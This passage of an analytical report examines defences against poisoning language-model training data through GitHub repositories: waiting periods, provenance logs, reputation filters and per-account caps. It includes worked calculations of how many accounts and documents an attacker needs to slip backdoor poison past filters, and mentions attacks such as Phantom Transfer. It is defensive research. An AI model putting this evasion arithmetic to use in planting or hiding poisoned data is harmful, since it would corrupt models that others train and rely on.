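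A waiting period delays clean data instead of discarding it. The developer holds new files for some months, then checks whether GitHub or anyone else has found a problem. Data on fake stars from He and colleagues suggest this could work against some attackers, since most repositories with fake-star campaigns later disappeared from GitHub but few others did. Dropping everything that had disappeared since the crawl would therefore have removed most of the bad repositories while losing fairly little clean data.

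Those repositories mostly carried malware, though, which gives victims and GitHub a reason to report and remove them. Poisoned prose may go unnoticed however long the developer waits. The length of the wait also matters, because the XZ backdoor was public for 34 days before Andres Freund found it, and PolinRider's operators were still infecting repositories more than seven months after the first report. The developer would also have to measure the wait from the time of the push, because PolinRider kept the old commit dates.

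Many developers already train on code some time after it was collected, but don't check which repositories have disappeared in the meantime. Anyone who trains on The Stack v3, for example, could first check which repositories have disappeared since its August 2025 snapshot. The main drawback of waiting longer is that the model learns about new software later.

Developers can also inspect low-trust data more closely instead of discarding it all. In Ben Allal and colleagues' test, about 69 percent of the code came from repositories with fewer than five stars. Removing all of that code would discard 69 percent of the dataset, while running a detector on it with DeTBadCode's false positive rate of 8.3 percent would discard 5.7 percent. However, poison would get through if either the star threshold or the detector missed it. If 90 percent of the poison were in the low-trust group and the detector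 found 90 percent of that, the two steps together would catch 81 percent of the poison.

The detector's recall depends on how carefully the attacker hides the poisoned data. Bouaziz and colleagues made no attempt to hide their poisoned documents, and an ordinary quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes the opposite extreme, an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to filter out that attack's poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

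### Keeping records for later removal

*AI Integrity* also recommends storing the source address and time of every item of pretraining data, and a log of each change to it. These records don't block any poisoned data at first, but they let a developer act on later discoveries. For example, if researchers publish a list of stolen accounts, the developer can find every file that came from them.

Storing this information takes little space. A 40-character commit identifier, an account number and a push time take up about 56 bytes per file, or about 33 gigabytes for the 583 million files in the full Stack v2. Saving each account's age and history at the time of the crawl would also help, because GitHub may later delete the account or the log.

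Deleting poisoned files does not repair a model that has already learned from them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its guide to attacks on machine learning that the way to remove their influence exactly is to retrain from scratch or from a suitable earlier copy of the model. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the data, starting from an earlier copy would avoid little retraining, because the first poisoned document will appear on average after about 0.4 percent of training and the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.

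### How much an attacker has to plant

A worked example shows how far filters and caps raise the attacker's costs. It rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker needs 250 documents to survive, the number that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.
- The filter has recall r, meaning that it removes a share r of the poisoned documents.
- Preparing an account costs $10. This is a round number for illustration, not a market price.

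If the filter judges each document independently, the attacker must plant

250 / (1 − r)

documents on average. That is 2,500 at 90 percent recall, 25,000 at 99 percent and 250,000 at 99.9 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of at least 250 survivors at 90 percent recall, the attacker would need about 2,760.

*AI Integrity* makes the same calculation in tokens, assuming 1,150 per document, and finds that 287 million poisoned tokens would be enough to defeat a filter with 99.9 percent recall. At the average of 1,680 tokens per document in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the figure is 420 million. Either amount is less than 0.0005 percent of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

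For a reputation filter, this calculation is misleading. All the documents from one account have the same reputation, so they usually pass or fail together. If an attacker puts 250 documents in one account and the filter catches 90 percent of such accounts, the average number of survivors is 25. But the actual result is either 0 or 250, and the attack has a 10 percent chance of getting everything through. With m such accounts, the chance that at least one passes is

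1 − rᵐ.

An attacker needs 22 accounts for a 90 percent chance of success if screening has 90 percent recall, and about 230 if it has 99 percent recall. Writing more documents takes little effort, so the attacker is limited by the number of accounts.

A cap changes this by forcing the attacker to get several accounts past the filter. With a cap of c documents per account, the attacker needs 250 / c accounts to pass and must prepare

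250 / (c × (1 − r))

accounts on average. The table gives the results. A cap of 250 has no effect on this attack, because one account can still supply every document.

| Cap per account | Accounts that must pass | Accounts to prepare at 90% recall | Cost | Accounts to prepare at 99% recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 10 | $100 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | $500 | 500 | $5,000 |
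| 10 | 25 | 250 | $2,500 | 2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 2,500 | $25,000 | 25,000 | $250,000 |

A cap of 10 makes the attack 25 times as expensive at either level of recall. This has the same effect as raising recall from 90 to 99.6 percent without a cap, and a developer can apply the cap without knowing which accounts are bad.

These figures still assume that each account passes or fails the filter independently, which is not true under a fixed rule. If the rule requires an account to be two years old and have five stars, an attacker who prepares every account identically will get all of them through or none. An attacker who knows the rule therefore needs only the number of accounts in the second column. With a cap of 10, that is 25 accounts, or $250 if $10 per account is enough to meet the rule. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping the details of filters secret for this reason. Secrecy is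 harder for open datasets, whose makers usually publish their thresholds, and an attacker could guess a simple rule anyway.

The effort needed to get around a cap also depends on the type of attacker. An infiltrator who needs 25 trusted identities has to earn trust 25 times, but a thief with PolinRider's 2,330 accounts could plant up to 23,300 documents under a cap of 10. That is far more than 250, but less than a twentieth of the roughly 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. Caps may therefore work better against attacks that need many poisoned documents, though nobody has established how many a precise malicious command requires.

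### Clean files lost for each poisoned file

Poison is so rare that even an accurate filter removes mostly clean files. If a dataset has C clean files and P poisoned ones, and the filter's false positive rate is f, then

clean files lost per poisoned file removed = (f × C) / (r × P).

The next table assumes 583 million clean files, 2,500 poisoned ones and 90 percent recall, so each filter removes 2,250 poisoned files. The false positive rates come from tests described earlier, except for the round figure of 1 percent. None of those tests measured recall against poisoned training data on GitHub, so equal recall is an assumption that makes the false positive rates easier to compare.

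| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Clean files lost | Lost per poisoned file removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Nealon's searches of contributor records | 870,000 | 390 |
| 1% | Illustration | 5.8 million | 2,600 |
| 8.3% | DeTBadCode | 48 million | 21,500 |
| 69% | Five-star rule, treating volume as files | 402 million | 179,000 |

A developer could easily do without 1 percent of a dataset, even though that means discarding 2,600 harmless files for every poisoned one. Treating the flagged authors as suspects would be much harder to justify, because almost all of them would be innocent. Checking the flagged files by hand is impractical, because at one minute each, the 5.8 million files would take one person nearly 50 years of full-time work.

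The ratio also changes with the size of the attack. If the dataset contained only 250 poisoned files, the same filter would discard about 26,000 clean files for each poisoned one it removed. If there were no attack, it would discard the same 5.8 million clean files without removing any poisoned ones. The total share of clean data lost is therefore a better guide to the filter's downside, since a developer can measure it without knowing how many files are poisoned.

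### Official guidance and tests

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and partners in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to record the origin of their data in a signed database whose entries nobody can secretly change. It also recommends that organisations use hashes to detect altered files, and that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.

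These records show where data came from and whether it has changed, but not whether the original author was honest. The guidance sets no minimum account age, star count or contributor score. For web crawls, it describes judgements about which domains to trust as "ad-hoc and insufficient" and suggests relying on material that appears on many different sites. A network like Pravda could pass that test. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly to avoid it until better systems for establishing trust exist.

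The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. But results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this dilution is not a reliable defence.

NIST likewise recommends recording where datasets come from and checking downloads against published hashes. It lists Deep Partition Aggregation among the defences with a mathematical guarantee, but notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers. It warns that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult", and advises developers to assume, when designing applications, that the model may be compromised.

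Neither document reports a test of reputation signals. A brief search of research papers also found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that ran a metadata filter on real poisoned training data and measured the filter's recall. The 2025 survey *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* still lists filtering by source as future work. It identifies two obstacles: ensuring that trusted sources are reliable, and finding enough good data after excluding the rest.

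The closest evidence comes from related problems. StarScout found most of the repositories in a known malware operation, but those repositories were meant to infect people's computers, not to poison training data. Baracaldo and colleagues tested a filter based on the data's origin, but they simulated the sensors and generated the origin records themselves. *AI Integrity* cites a case in which someone known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub repositories to backdoor DeepSeek R1, a widely used open model. This seems to conflict with Semgrep's statement that there was no public evidence of such an attack, and *AI Integrity* does not say how the accounts or repositories would have scored.

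A developer could run a basic test of a reputation filter without poisoning a model. *AI Integrity* suggests planting known malicious samples in the data to check that filters catch them. For a reputation filter, each sample would also need a realistic account record, based on new accounts, Jia Tan's account or the accounts of PolinRider's victims. The developer could then count how many samples of each kind got through and calculate recall separately for each type of attacker. The share of ordinary files removed in the same run would approximate the false positive rate.
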